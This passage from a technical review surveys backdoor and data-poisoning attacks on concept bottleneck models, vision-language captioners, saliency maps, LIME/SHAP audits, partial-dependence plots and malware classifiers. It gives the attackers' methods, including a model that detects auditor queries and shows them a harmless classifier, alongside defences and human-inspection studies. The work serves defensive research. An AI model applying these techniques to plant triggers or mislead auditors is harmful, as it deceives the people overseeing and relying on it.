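for every other class l. In the example, this is 2.5 or 2, depending on the numbering, so the largest whole number of concepts is 2 in either case.

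Even if all nine models agree, the guarantee covers at most four concepts. The main experiments used four groups for birds, where a unanimous vote certifies at most two concepts, and six for animals, where it certifies at most three. The triggers had 20 concepts for birds and 17 for animals, far more than the guarantee covers. To certify a prediction against 20 concepts, at least 40 models would have to vote unanimously. On the bird data, each model would then have about three concepts, and three yes-or-no concepts have only eight combinations, too few to separate 200 species.

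The guarantee is pessimistic in one respect, because it allows for one corrupted group per trigger concept, even though several concepts may share a group. If all 20 trigger concepts described the colour of the wings, they might fall into one group and affect one vote. But if they fell at random into nine groups of equal size, they would reach about eight of them on average. Lai and colleagues also derive a tighter certificate for a whole test set, based on the fact that a trigger reaches the same groups for every image. This certificate still allows for one corrupted group per trigger concept, and they report no certified accuracy for either version.

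The proof also wrongly treats a model whose concepts the attacker left alone as if it had trained on clean data. CAT changes the label of each poisoned example as well as its concepts, and every group receives the example with the false label. In the cormorant example, a model that uses only bills and feet is unaffected by the spotted breast, but it still trains on a cormorant labelled "sparrow". The argument does hold for the clean-label version of the attack, where the labels stay correct.

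The certificate also does not cover changes to the image. It assumes that the attacker alters s concepts and leaves the rest unchanged, but a sticker or faint perturbation in the image passes through all m encoders and could change concepts in every group.

### What the vote achieved

ConceptGuard often worked against triggers this large, even though the certificate doesn't apply to them. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it lowered the ASR of CAT+ from 89.68% to 17.16% on birds and from 63.81% to 9.24% on animals. Clean accuracy hardly changed on the poisoned bird data and improved by two to three points on the animal data. Splitting the trigger probably helps because each model gets only a fragment of it, and clean images often contain the same fragment.

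Those figures are for the group numbers that Lai and colleagues selected. The next table shows the ASR for other group numbers, again at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Groups | CUB, CAT | CUB, CAT+ | AwA, CAT | AwA, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.7% | 89.7% | 48.2% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 42.8% | 28.8% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 17.2% | 48.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 26.0% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 67.5% |
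| 6 | 23.8% | 20.1% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| 7 | 15.4% | 24.5% | 17.7% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 30.9% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

The results on AwA are erratic. With five groups, CAT+ succeeded slightly more often than with no defence, while with four or six it mostly failed. A defender doesn't know the trigger and can't tell in advance which number of groups will break it up. Using more groups seems safer, but the compute needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

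ConceptGuard was also weaker against heavier poisoning. At a 10% poisoning rate on birds, CAT+ succeeded 34.21% of the time with four groups and 51.72% with eight. When the CAT trigger used 23 concepts, ConceptGuard with four groups made the attack slightly more successful at both 2% and 10% poisoning.

These attackers didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could run the same clustering, since it depends only on the concepts' names, and put small triggers in more than half the groups. Lai and colleagues don't test this. Their defence also makes the model harder to interpret, because the user has several explanations to check, and some may come from models that voted for a different class.

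### Triggers that are really in the picture

CAT relies on false concepts, which a careful user can spot. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a concept that is present in some images. *C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did this with image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text.

The attacker picks a concept, such as a clock, and scores every training image for how strongly it shows that concept. One of the scoring methods uses concept activation vectors and two others use CBMs, so interpretability tools help the attacker here. The attacker then relabels the highest-scoring images, usually the top 1%, as the target class without changing the images themselves. After training, the model should give the target label to any new image that shows a clock strongly enough.

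Hu and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% for each of ten concepts on CIFAR-10. The backdoored models' clean accuracy was between 96.4% and 97.8%, compared with 98.1% for a clean model. For the concepts they list, the ASR was about 94% to 96% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 90% to 94% on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

In the CIFAR-10 tests, "airplane" was both the target class and one of the trigger concepts, so even a model with no backdoor would correctly label nearly all of those trigger images as airplanes. This inflates the result for "airplane" and may also inflate the one for "engine". "Oven" and "clock" are fairer tests, but CIFAR-10's classes are all vehicles and animals, so its photographs rarely show either object. The images that score highest for "oven" are probably ones the network represents as somewhat oven-like, and a person might see no oven in them.

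The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence that the backdoor is hard to remove. After each of five defences, the attack still succeeded at least 90.8% of the time, while the success rate of BadNets fell to 3.1% or less. Several of these defences disrupt or remove unusual patterns in the image, so they miss a trigger that is an ordinary part of the scene.

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* describes a similar attack on models that write captions. If a training image strongly shows the chosen concept, such as a dog, the attacker inserts a fixed phrase into its caption. With LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, the phrase appeared in 95.8% to 100% of captions for images with the concept, depending on the dataset. On COCO, the largest dataset, the attack lowered the score of ordinary captions from 137.8 to 118.0 on a standard measure of agreement with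 human captions. An autoencoder that redraws each image to remove triggers stopped attacks that rely on added patterns, but not this one, because the redrawn image still shows the concept.

The same study also shows how an attacker can use readable weights. In its other attack, which uses a temporary concept layer, the attacker looks up the concepts with the largest weights for the word "cat" and trains the model to suppress them. None of the training captions mention cats. On COCO, the finished model left out the cat in 98.9% of the cases where a clean model had mentioned it, compared with only 34.1% on the much smaller Flickr8k dataset.

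Ordinary images can set off a natural trigger, which is a disadvantage for the attacker compared with a BadNets patch. A buyer's test set may well contain images of clocks or dogs, and if the model misclassifies nearly all of them in the same way, someone who sorts the errors by subject could notice. The attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a rare concept, because the errors then have little effect on overall accuracy.

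Neither study attacked a deployed CBM, but the design suggests what a user of one would see. Suppose "clock" is one of the model's concepts and the attacker has relabelled training pictures of clocks as airplanes. Given a new picture with a clock, the model would correctly report a clock and then answer "airplane". A user who checked the displayed concepts against the picture would find no mistake. The user would have to notice that the concepts don't support the answer, which is easy with a clock and an airplane but much harder if the concept is a plausible sign of the wrong class, such as a forked tail for the wrong species of bird.

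The planted link is in the last part of the model. If that part is a single linear layer, as in the original bird CBM, an inspector could find an unexpectedly large weight from "clock" to "airplane" without seeing any triggered image. The bird and animal models that Lai and colleagues attacked have a 512-unit hidden layer between the concepts and the label, so no single weight links a concept to a label. If "clock" isn't on the list of concepts, the encoder has to encode the clock's presence using the listed concepts. It might predict wings and a tail, and the user could then see that the picture shows neither.

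## Attacks on post-hoc explanations, and how they compare

An opaque classifier and its post-hoc explanation are separate functions of the same weights. The classifier turns an input into an answer, and the explanation method uses the input and the model to explain that answer. An attacker can train the model to change either the answers or the explanations while hardly changing the other.

Suppose a lender records each applicant's monthly income, x₁, and a twelfth of their annual income, x₂, and the two are always equal. The model's score is x₁ + k(x₂ − x₁). The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so k doesn't affect their scores. But a gradient-based explanation, which measures how much the score would change if one input changed slightly, gives x₁ a weight of 1 − k and x₂ a weight of k. With k = 0, only x₁ seems to matter. With k = 10, a high monthly income seems to count heavily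 against the applicant. Comparing the models' scores on real applicants can't distinguish them. Images give an attacker far more room to change explanations this way, because they have thousands of pixels and neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

### Same answer, different explanation

In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2022) built a backdoor that changes only the saliency map. They describe it as the first of its kind, but the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) mentions an earlier network with manipulated maps, where a trigger restored the originals.

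The attacker starts with a trained network, keeps a frozen copy and fine-tunes the network with two losses:

- for clean images, (βL_c + αL_s) / (α + β + 1)
- for images with the trigger, (βL_c + L_p) / (α + β + 1)

L_c is the ordinary classification loss, with the correct label in both cases. L_s measures how much the saliency map differs from the frozen copy's map. L_p trains the model to produce the attacker's desired map for a triggered image, and α and β set the balance between the terms. In the targeted version, the desired map highlights only the edges of the image. In the untargeted version, L_p penalises importance at the pixels that originally mattered most.

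The triggers were a popular photo filter for bird pictures and a moiré pattern for chest X-rays. Moiré patterns often appear when someone photographs a screen, so a doctor could set off the backdoor by accident when photographing an X-ray on a monitor. The network would give its usual diagnosis, but the explanation would highlight an irrelevant part of the chest.

The attack worked best on Grad-CAM, which combines the network's late feature maps, weighted by their effect on the chosen class. On the bird pictures, the trigger misdirected 98.1% to 99.8% of the Grad-CAM maps, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. Plain gradient maps were harder to control, with success rates between 43.5% and 79.1%, and one network's clean accuracy fell from 80.6% to 73.3%. Fang and Choromanska counted a map as misdirected if L_p was below a threshold that varied by method, so these rates are only roughly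 comparable.

They conclude that existing defences don't work. Neural Cleanse was unlikely to work, because it searches for triggers that change the prediction. But their results for smoothing the X-rays are more encouraging. Smoothing cut the success rate of the targeted Grad-CAM attack from 83.7% to 17.5%, while the network's average AUROC (which measures how well the network ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.837 to 0.819. The untargeted attack still worked 53.8% of the time.

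### A different answer with the reason hidden

In a network with an ordinary backdoor, saliency maps tend to highlight the trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, trained networks whose maps don't. Their loss for an input x with label y is

(1 − λ) · C(x, y) + λ · D(E(x), r)

C is the classification loss, E(x) is the explanation, r is the explanation the attacker wants, and D measures the difference between the two. For clean images, r is the original network's map. For triggered images, the attacker chooses r according to the aim:

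- To fool the explanation alone, r is a fixed shape and the label stays correct.
- For a red herring, the label is the attacker's target and r is a misleading map, such as the original with its high and low values swapped.
- For a full disguise, the label is again the target, but r is the map that the original network produced for the same image without the trigger.

During training, the attacker has to calculate how the explanation changes with the weights. If the explanation is a gradient, this requires a second derivative, which is zero for the usual ReLU units because their graph consists of two straight lines. Noppel and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during fine-tuning and restored them afterwards.

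A patch can decide the answer without showing up in a gradient map because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If the target class's score has levelled off once the patch is present, slightly altering the patch barely changes the score, so the patch's gradient is close to zero.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger, the full disguise had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% to 100% across three explanation methods. Clean accuracy was 90.9% to 91.9%, compared with 91.9% before the attack. The red herring had a similar ASR of 99.4% to 100%. The disguised backdoors also evaded two automatic defences that look for triggers in saliency maps.

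A second explanation method can expose the manipulation. In the version of the attack that replaces the map with a fixed square, a network trained to fool Grad-CAM produced a map close to the square on Grad-CAM (an average squared difference of 0.043) but far from it on plain gradients (2.315). An attacker can train against several methods at once, and Noppel and colleagues fooled all three this way. But they point out that the attacker doesn't know which method an analyst will use, and that covering every possibility would probably take too much computation. Averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image weakened the attack slightly, until they included the averaging in the attacker's training. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence based on batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal activations.

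All these attacks, like the disguise for PIP-Net, require control of the training process. The form of the trigger can also help hide it. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in object detectors whose trigger is spatial rather than a visual pattern, and Grad-CAM maps did not reveal the trigger's location or form.

More recent work also disguises attention maps, which show how much weight a vision transformer gives to each patch of an image. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) alternates between small adjustments to the trigger and to the network, keeping the attention maps of triggered images close to those of clean ones. The trigger works in any patch of the image, with an average success rate of 99.13% across four datasets. Unlike a saliency map, attention weights are part of the computation that produces the answer. But the network also passes on the content of each patch, so the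 answer can change while the attention weights hardly change.

### Fooling LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs. To explain one prediction, they make many altered copies of the input, run the model on them, and fit a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show how much each feature mattered. LIME adds random noise to the features, while SHAP replaces some features with typical values from other records.

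LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by querying the model on altered copies of the input. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that exploits how often these copies look unlike real records. The attacker in the paper is a company that wants to deploy a biased model but must let regulators query it.

1. The company builds a biased classifier f, which in the experiments decided entirely by race or sex.
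2. It also builds a harmless classifier ψ, which decides by an irrelevant feature.
3. It makes altered copies of its own data, as LIME or SHAP would, and trains a detector to distinguish them from real records.
4. The deployed model answers with f if the input looks real and with ψ if it looks altered.

Real people therefore get the biased decision, but the explanation comes mostly from ψ's outputs. This reverses the usual backdoor, because the model misbehaves on ordinary inputs and the auditor's artificial-looking queries trigger good behaviour.

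The table shows how often the attack removed race or sex from first place in the explanation, and how often the deployed model agreed with f on real records.

| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with f, LIME attack | Agreement with f, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

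SHAP was harder to fool, and the attack on it made the model depart further from f on real records. On the crime data, the model disagreed with f on a quarter of real records because the detector mistook real records for altered ones. If ψ agrees with f half the time by chance, the detector must have misjudged about half the real records, so the model was much less biased on them than its owner intended. When ψ used two irrelevant features instead of one, the SHAP attack succeeded only 67% of the time on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data.

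Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (*SHLIME*, 2025) reproduced the COMPAS results and tried a defence that multiplies each feature's LIME and SHAP values. The combination withstood more accurate detectors than SHAP alone did, and then failed more gradually than LIME. But they tested it only against detectors that targeted either LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need a detector built for the combination.

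Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) demonstrated further attacks on methods of this type in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*. The problem is more general than any one method. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that a company can present an unfair model as fair, even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. An auditor who could inspect the model of Slack and colleagues would find a detector and two classifiers, a design that would be hard to justify.

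### Poisoning the data used for an audit

Some explanations also depend on a dataset, which an attacker can poison instead. A partial-dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. For each value z, the auditor sets the feature to z in every record and averages the model's predictions.

Suppose a model predicts a heart attack only for men with high blood pressure. If half the records show high blood pressure, the plot rises from 0 for women to 0.5 for men. If the model's developer gives the auditor a dataset in which only a tenth of the records show it, the plot rises to 0.1. The model hasn't changed, but it now seems to depend much less on sex.

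Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, automated this attack. One of their methods repeatedly mutates and recombines copies of the dataset and keeps those whose plots are closest to the target. In a real heart-disease dataset, they hid a model's dependence on sex by altering three other variables, whose distributions changed only slightly. The attack assumes that the auditor can't get the original data.

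How far the attack could move a plot depended on the model. On the heart data, the average distance (in units of 10⁻⁶) was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. A linear model's plot moves little because each feature's contribution to the prediction doesn't depend on the other features. Changing the other features can raise or lower the whole plot but can't change its slope.

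The decision tree's result shows the risk of explaining a readable model indirectly. The tree was deep, but anyone can still follow its tests, and changing the audit data doesn't alter them. The tree's plot was easier to manipulate than the neural network's because a tree's response to one feature can depend heavily on other features.

### Using explanations to choose a trigger

Explanations can also help an attacker design a backdoor. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues considered security companies that train on files submitted by the public. Antivirus programs label these files, so the attack has to be clean-label. The attacker adds a trigger, a particular combination of feature values, to harmless files, submits them, and later adds the same trigger to malware.

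SHAP values show which features push the classifier towards "malware" or "harmless". In one strategy, the attacker adds up each feature's absolute SHAP values over the dataset, picks the features with the largest totals, and gives them values that are rare or only weakly linked to either class. In another, the attacker picks a feature and value that strongly indicate harmless software, keeps only the files with that value, and repeats the search among them. This produces a trigger made of a combination of values found in actual harmless files.

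On LightGBM, a large tree ensemble for Windows programs, the first strategy needed only 8 of 2,351 features. At a 1% poisoning rate, the classifier missed more than 97% of the triggered malware that it would otherwise have caught, while overall accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack on a neural network needed a larger trigger of 32 features, with which the network missed about 95%.

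These figures assume that the attacker can set any feature. Severi and colleagues could reliably edit only 17 features of real Windows programs. With only those features and the same poisoning rate, the first strategy succeeded 41% to 44% of the time on LightGBM and the second about 17%. But the second is harder to filter out. An anomaly detector that used only the 32 most important features removed all 6,000 poisoned files from the first strategy but only 204 from the second. In the first case it also removed more than 11,000 harmless files. When the detector used all the features, it caught about 1% of the poisoned files, so knowing which features matter helped the defender as well as the attacker.

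An attacker can get much of this guidance from a readable model without SHAP. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so an attacker who knows the weights and averages can calculate it. Severi and colleagues note that tree-based models have their own measure of feature importance, based on how often the trees split on a feature and how well those splits separate the classes. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear last layer, the attacker can look up which concepts count towards the target class.

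But keeping a model opaque may not hinder an attacker much. When Severi and colleagues chose the trigger with a neural network they had trained themselves, the trigger still fooled LightGBM about 82% of the time. An attacker with only a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it. In their attacks on two simpler kinds of model, a random forest for PDF files missed about 79% of triggered malware at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and a linear classifier for Android apps missed about 57% at 2%. For the linear classifier, they took the SHAP values from a separate tree ensemble, so they didn't test what an attacker gains by reading the classifier's weights.

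*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues) proposes using differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise, to protect the explanations that online services return. The owner of a rule list can't do the same, because altered rules would no longer be the ones the model uses. In text models, explanations may be less useful to the attacker. *Trigger Where It Hurts* (2025) argues that explanations don't identify the best position for a trigger in advance and are too slow for real-time use.

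### Comparison with attacks on built-in explanations

The first five rows of the table cover the attacks in this section, and the other five cover attacks on interpretable models.

| Attack | Power needed | What the attacker alters | Clean-accuracy cost | Success rate | Where a trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Choromanska, Grad-CAM on birds | Control of training | Saliency map only | At most 1.4 points | 98.1–99.8% of maps | Filter on the image |
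| Noppel and colleagues, full disguise | Control of training | Prediction, while keeping the old map | At most 1.0 point | 99.8–100% | Patch in the image; other explanation methods |
| Slack and colleagues | Ownership of the model | Answers to an auditor's queries | Up to 25% disagreement with the biased model | 67–100% of explanations | Detector inside the model |
| Baniecki and colleagues, partial dependence | Control of the audit data | Plot only | None | Not measured as a rate | Differences from the original data |
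| Severi and colleagues, LightGBM | Supplying 1% of the data, with any feature editable | Prediction | Under 0.1 points | Over 97% | Poisoned training files |
| Rules planted in tree ensembles | Control of training, or editing the model | Rules | At most 0.1 points | 100% | Planted rules |
| BadNets on DeepProbLog, multiplication | Supplying 10% of the data | Digit recognised by the encoder | Almost none | 0–99.9%, depending on the target | Wrong digit on display |
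| BadRNL on rationale models | Control of training | Generator and predictor | At most 1.6 points | 100% | Trigger in the rationale |
| CAT+ on a bird model, 10% poisoning | Altering concept annotations and labels | Link from concepts to label | 5.2 points | 93.0% with concepts overwritten, 53.3% with altered images | False concepts; an oversized class |
| Baniecki and Biecek, disguised PIP-Net | Control of training | Encoder and prototype scores | 0.1–5.3 points | 74.6–91.0% | Changed scores; sometimes a box on the trigger |

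We can't use these rates to rank the models by safety, because some measure predictions and others measure explanations. The tasks also range from two classes to 200, and the attackers range from data suppliers to the model's owner. Noppel and colleagues used tiny images and a single trigger, for example, while the PIP-Net attack had to work with four triggers in any corner of a medical image. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would attach a plain classifier and an interpretable one to the same encoder, attack both with the same trigger and access, and compare how well each attack stayed hidden.

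An attacker can change a model's answer without changing its saliency map at all. But if the model's final classifier receives only the readable values, the attacker has to change at least one of them to change the answer, which is why the disguise for PIP-Net couldn't be perfect.

Comparing attacks within each study gives some evidence that this matters in practice. In Noppel and colleagues' study, keeping the old explanation was no harder than replacing it, since both attacks succeeded at least 99.4% of the time. In PIP-Net, keeping it lowered the success rate in all six settings, by 0.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Other factors, such as the hand-set loss weights, may explain part of that drop.

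The constraint applies only if nothing bypasses the readable values. It doesn't apply in PASTA, where the content of the patches bypasses the attention weights. Even where the constraint applies, the readable values can be false. In malware detection, Noppel and colleagues preferred a red herring to a full disguise, because a full disguise would label a file harmless while listing its malicious features, which makes no sense. An attacker targeting an interpretable malware detector would have the same reason to produce false evidence that supports the false answer.

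The attacker must therefore corrupt something the explanation depends on. Attacks usually corrupted the encoder, as with PIP-Net and DeepProbLog. The attack that replaced bird prototypes with car parts instead changed what the readable parts stood for. The weak point can also be after the readable layer, as with CAT and the sparse-autoencoder attack.

Explanations from prototype-based networks are also partly post-hoc, because the software draws the boxes and example patches separately from the scores that determine the answer. A displayed concept value is the same number the final classifier receives, so it needs no extra step.

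## Whether people and software find the trigger

A person or program can use readable values to catch an attack only by checking them and recognising what is wrong. The most encouraging evidence that this happens comes from accidental correlations. Medical datasets often contain marks with no medical meaning that happen to predict the label, and a network learns to rely on them much as it learns a backdoor.

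### Shortcuts that nobody planted

ISIC, the collection of skin photographs that Baniecki and Biecek used for their backdoors, contains a well-known example. About half of its benign lesions appear next to coloured calibration patches, and none of the malignant ones do. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained a PIP-Net on these photographs and found that 43 of its prototypes responded to the patches. They then pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions and tested the network on them before and after setting the weights of those prototypes to zero.

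| Test images | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with patches | 100% | 99.9% |

Viewed as a backdoor trigger, the patch switched the answer to "benign" for roughly 86% of the malignant lesions that the network otherwise recognised. That is close to the success rates of the planted triggers in Baniecki and Biecek's study. Disabling the prototypes removed almost all of its effect, lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points and required no retraining. An ordinary network has no list of parts that would let a doctor disable the bad ones.

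This tested repair more than discovery, because Nauta and colleagues already knew about the patches and used existing outlines of them to pick out the 43 prototypes. They point out that someone without the outlines could have checked the prototypes by hand, since only 119 affected the answer.

Nauta and colleagues' work on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital is a better example of discovery. While looking through the network's prototypes, they noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" responded only to one particular view. The hospital takes that view only in the emergency room, of patients who can't move, and most of them probably have a fracture. When the researchers disabled the 20 prototypes, the network gave a score of zero to about half of the images with that view, because it had no other evidence for its answer. The prototypes also revealed text in the corner of some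 hip images, as well as ankle images with casts and splints, which should not have been in the dataset.

Other prototypes were harder to judge. The most important one for hip fractures sat at the joint, often slightly above the break. It might have been detecting signs of arthritis, which becomes more common with age, as fractures do. A few ankle prototypes marked soft tissue with no apparent medical relevance. Nauta and colleagues left these cases open even with a trauma surgeon's help. A model can also use age as a shortcut. The University of Twente's *Developing AI that doctors can trust* describes a model that associated wrinkled skin with fractures because over 90% of the X-rays of elderly people showed a fracture.

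### Turning an objection into a repair

Deleting a prototype only helps if the network has learned something better to replace it. Two methods therefore retrain the network after a user objects to part of it.

ProtoPDebug, from *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), works on networks like ProtoPNet. A user reviews the prototypes and marks any that seem to rely on something irrelevant. The method adds the corresponding image patches to a "forget" list, and can add patches from good prototypes to a "remember" list. It then fine-tunes the network with two extra losses. One penalises a class's prototypes based on their strongest response to any "forget" patch, and the other rewards them based on their weakest response to any "remember" patch. The user inspects the result and can start another round.

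*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) introduced CBDebug, which instead changes the weight of each training image. A standard test case uses bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and land birds over land. Suppose that 90 of 100 waterbirds are over water and 10 over land, that 100 land birds have the opposite split, and that a user has marked the background concepts as irrelevant.

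1. CBDebug uses the network's own concept scores to estimate how strongly each image shows the marked concepts.
2. It shuffles the labels, so that each combination of bird and background would occur about 50 times.
3. It trains a small classifier to distinguish real combinations from shuffled ones, and converts the result into weights. A waterbird over water gets a weight of about 50/90, or 0.56, and a waterbird over land gets 50/10, or 5.
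4. Each combination now has a total weight of 50, so the background no longer predicts the label.
5. It also pastes or blends the unwanted concepts into images with low weights, keeps their labels, and retrains the network.

Six people used the method on two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift. They tested it with two kinds of model, PIP-Net and a concept bottleneck model that uses CLIP to score concepts described in words. The table shows accuracy on the group of images that the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds over land.

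| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Concept model, birds | Concept model, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug helped in all four cases, though the results for the concept model on birds varied greatly between sessions (standard deviation 16.2 points). ProtoPDebug made no difference here, but its competitors ran the test. Simply removing concepts worked on PIP-Net, which has 100 to 200 of them, but seriously damaged the other model, which has only 10 to 30. After ordinary retraining, the shortcut often returned in another form. For example, when users removed concepts such as "beach" and "lake", the retrained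 model began to rely on "water".

Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, instead of a user, judge the concepts by their names. With the model's feedback, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on birds to 58.3%, slightly higher than with human feedback. On photographs of faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Why a planted trigger is harder to find

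The inspectors looked at data that contained the coloured patches. About 44% of the ISIC training photographs had them, so they filled the gallery of prototypes, whereas a gallery made from clean images can't show a planted trigger. Even a user with the poisoned training data would have far fewer examples to find. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a dataset of this size would contain about 190 triggered images, compared with the 8,500 that had patches, and nobody has tested whether PIP-Net would still learn a prototype for the trigger.

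Nothing in training pushed the network to disguise its patch prototypes, either, whereas the disguising attack on PIP-Net adds a loss for that purpose. Users could also easily reject the patches, since a coloured sticker plainly has nothing to do with cancer. CAT, the attack on concept bottleneck models, uses concepts that belong in a bird classifier, such as a spotted breast. A user of CBDebug would have no reason to mark that concept as irrelevant, and removing it would make the model worse at recognising the species for which it matters. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that their method doesn't handle concepts that mislead the model about only some classes.

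Even a user who marked the trigger might not fully repair the model. Reweighting relies on exceptions, such as the ten waterbirds over land, but in a typical poisoned dataset every image with the trigger carries the target label, so there are no exceptions to upweight. Pasting the trigger into clean images and keeping their labels would create some. CBDebug does something similar, but Enouen and Galhotra didn't test it on a backdoor.

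### Three experts and sixty lists of concepts

In CAT, Lai and colleagues asked three computer-vision experts to look for a planted trigger. They gave the experts 60 lists of concept values from the bird dataset and told them that 30 were poisoned. They also gave the task three times to GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images. The number of lists each inspector flagged can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

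| Inspector | Poisoned lists flagged, of 30 | Clean lists flagged, of 30 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 29 | 51.7% | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 9 | 48.3% | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 48.3% | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, run 1 | 26 | 30 | 43.3% | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, run 2 | 28 | 30 | 46.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, run 3 | 29 | 30 | 48.3% | 0.652 |
| Flagging every list | 30 | 30 | 50.0% | 0.667 |

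The last row shows the baseline of calling every list poisoned. This is right half the time (a precision of 0.5) and misses no poisoned lists (a recall of 1), so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. The best expert scored 0.007 higher by correctly identifying one clean list. GPT-4V scored below the baseline every time because it flagged all 30 clean lists as poisoned and missed a few poisoned ones.

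The experts' F1 scores varied widely mainly because the experts differed in how readily they flagged a list, rather than in skill. Flagging 17 lists at random would score about 0.36, and flagging three at random would score about 0.09. Experts 2 and 3 did about as well as random flagging, and none of the three experts could tell the lists apart.

The experts' comments fit with this. One compared the task to looking for a needle in a haystack and complained that many of the lists seemed mislabelled anyway. Lai and colleagues expected an attacker to use such errors as cover. Another expert looked for concepts that don't usually occur together, and noticed small disruptions but no consistent pattern.

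The test is still weak evidence that such triggers are hard to find. With 60 lists, an expert who could really get 60% right would score 50% or less about one time in 14. Even if we pool all 180 human judgements and treat them as independent, the true accuracy could be as high as 57%. The instructions also told the experts not to rely on the photographs or the labels. That ruled out the most natural check, which is to see whether the bird in the picture has a spotted breast, and it ruled out noticing that a cormorant carried the label "sparrow". (Expert 1 reported comparing concepts with images all the same.)

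A short program might have done better than any of them. Every poisoned list has the same values for all the trigger concepts, whatever the species. The plain version of CAT sets each trigger concept to its rarer value, so on the bird data the poisoned lists should have unusually many concepts marked as present. An obvious test would be to count those concepts, or to search for a large group of concepts that always take the same values across different species. Lai and colleagues report no such test. GPT-4V got one image and one list at a time, with a two-sentence prompt and no clean examples for comparison. Newer models are also far more capable, so its failure is weak evidence about automated inspection today.

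The experts also had no opaque model to compare with. Their failure shows only that these three people got nothing from the readable concept layer under these rules, not that such a layer is useless.

### What larger user studies found

Much larger experiments have tested whether transparency helps people notice a model's mistakes, though without an attacker. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Only some could see the model's weights. Those who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

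That is discouraging for local inspection, since a triggered input is also an unusual case on which the model makes a large mistake. But the comparison is limited, because a strange combination of rooms is visible in the apartment's description whether or not people see the model's weights, while a trigger may be visible only in the explanation.

HIVE (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested prototype-based networks and saliency maps on nearly 1,000 people. Participants saw explanations of correct and incorrect predictions and judged which predictions were correct. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did little to help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The patches that participants thought looked alike also differed from those the network matched. Kim and colleagues describe the excess trust as confirmation bias, in which people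 tend to be convinced by the reasons given for a prediction. The same tendency would help a red-herring backdoor, which gives plausible evidence for a false diagnosis.

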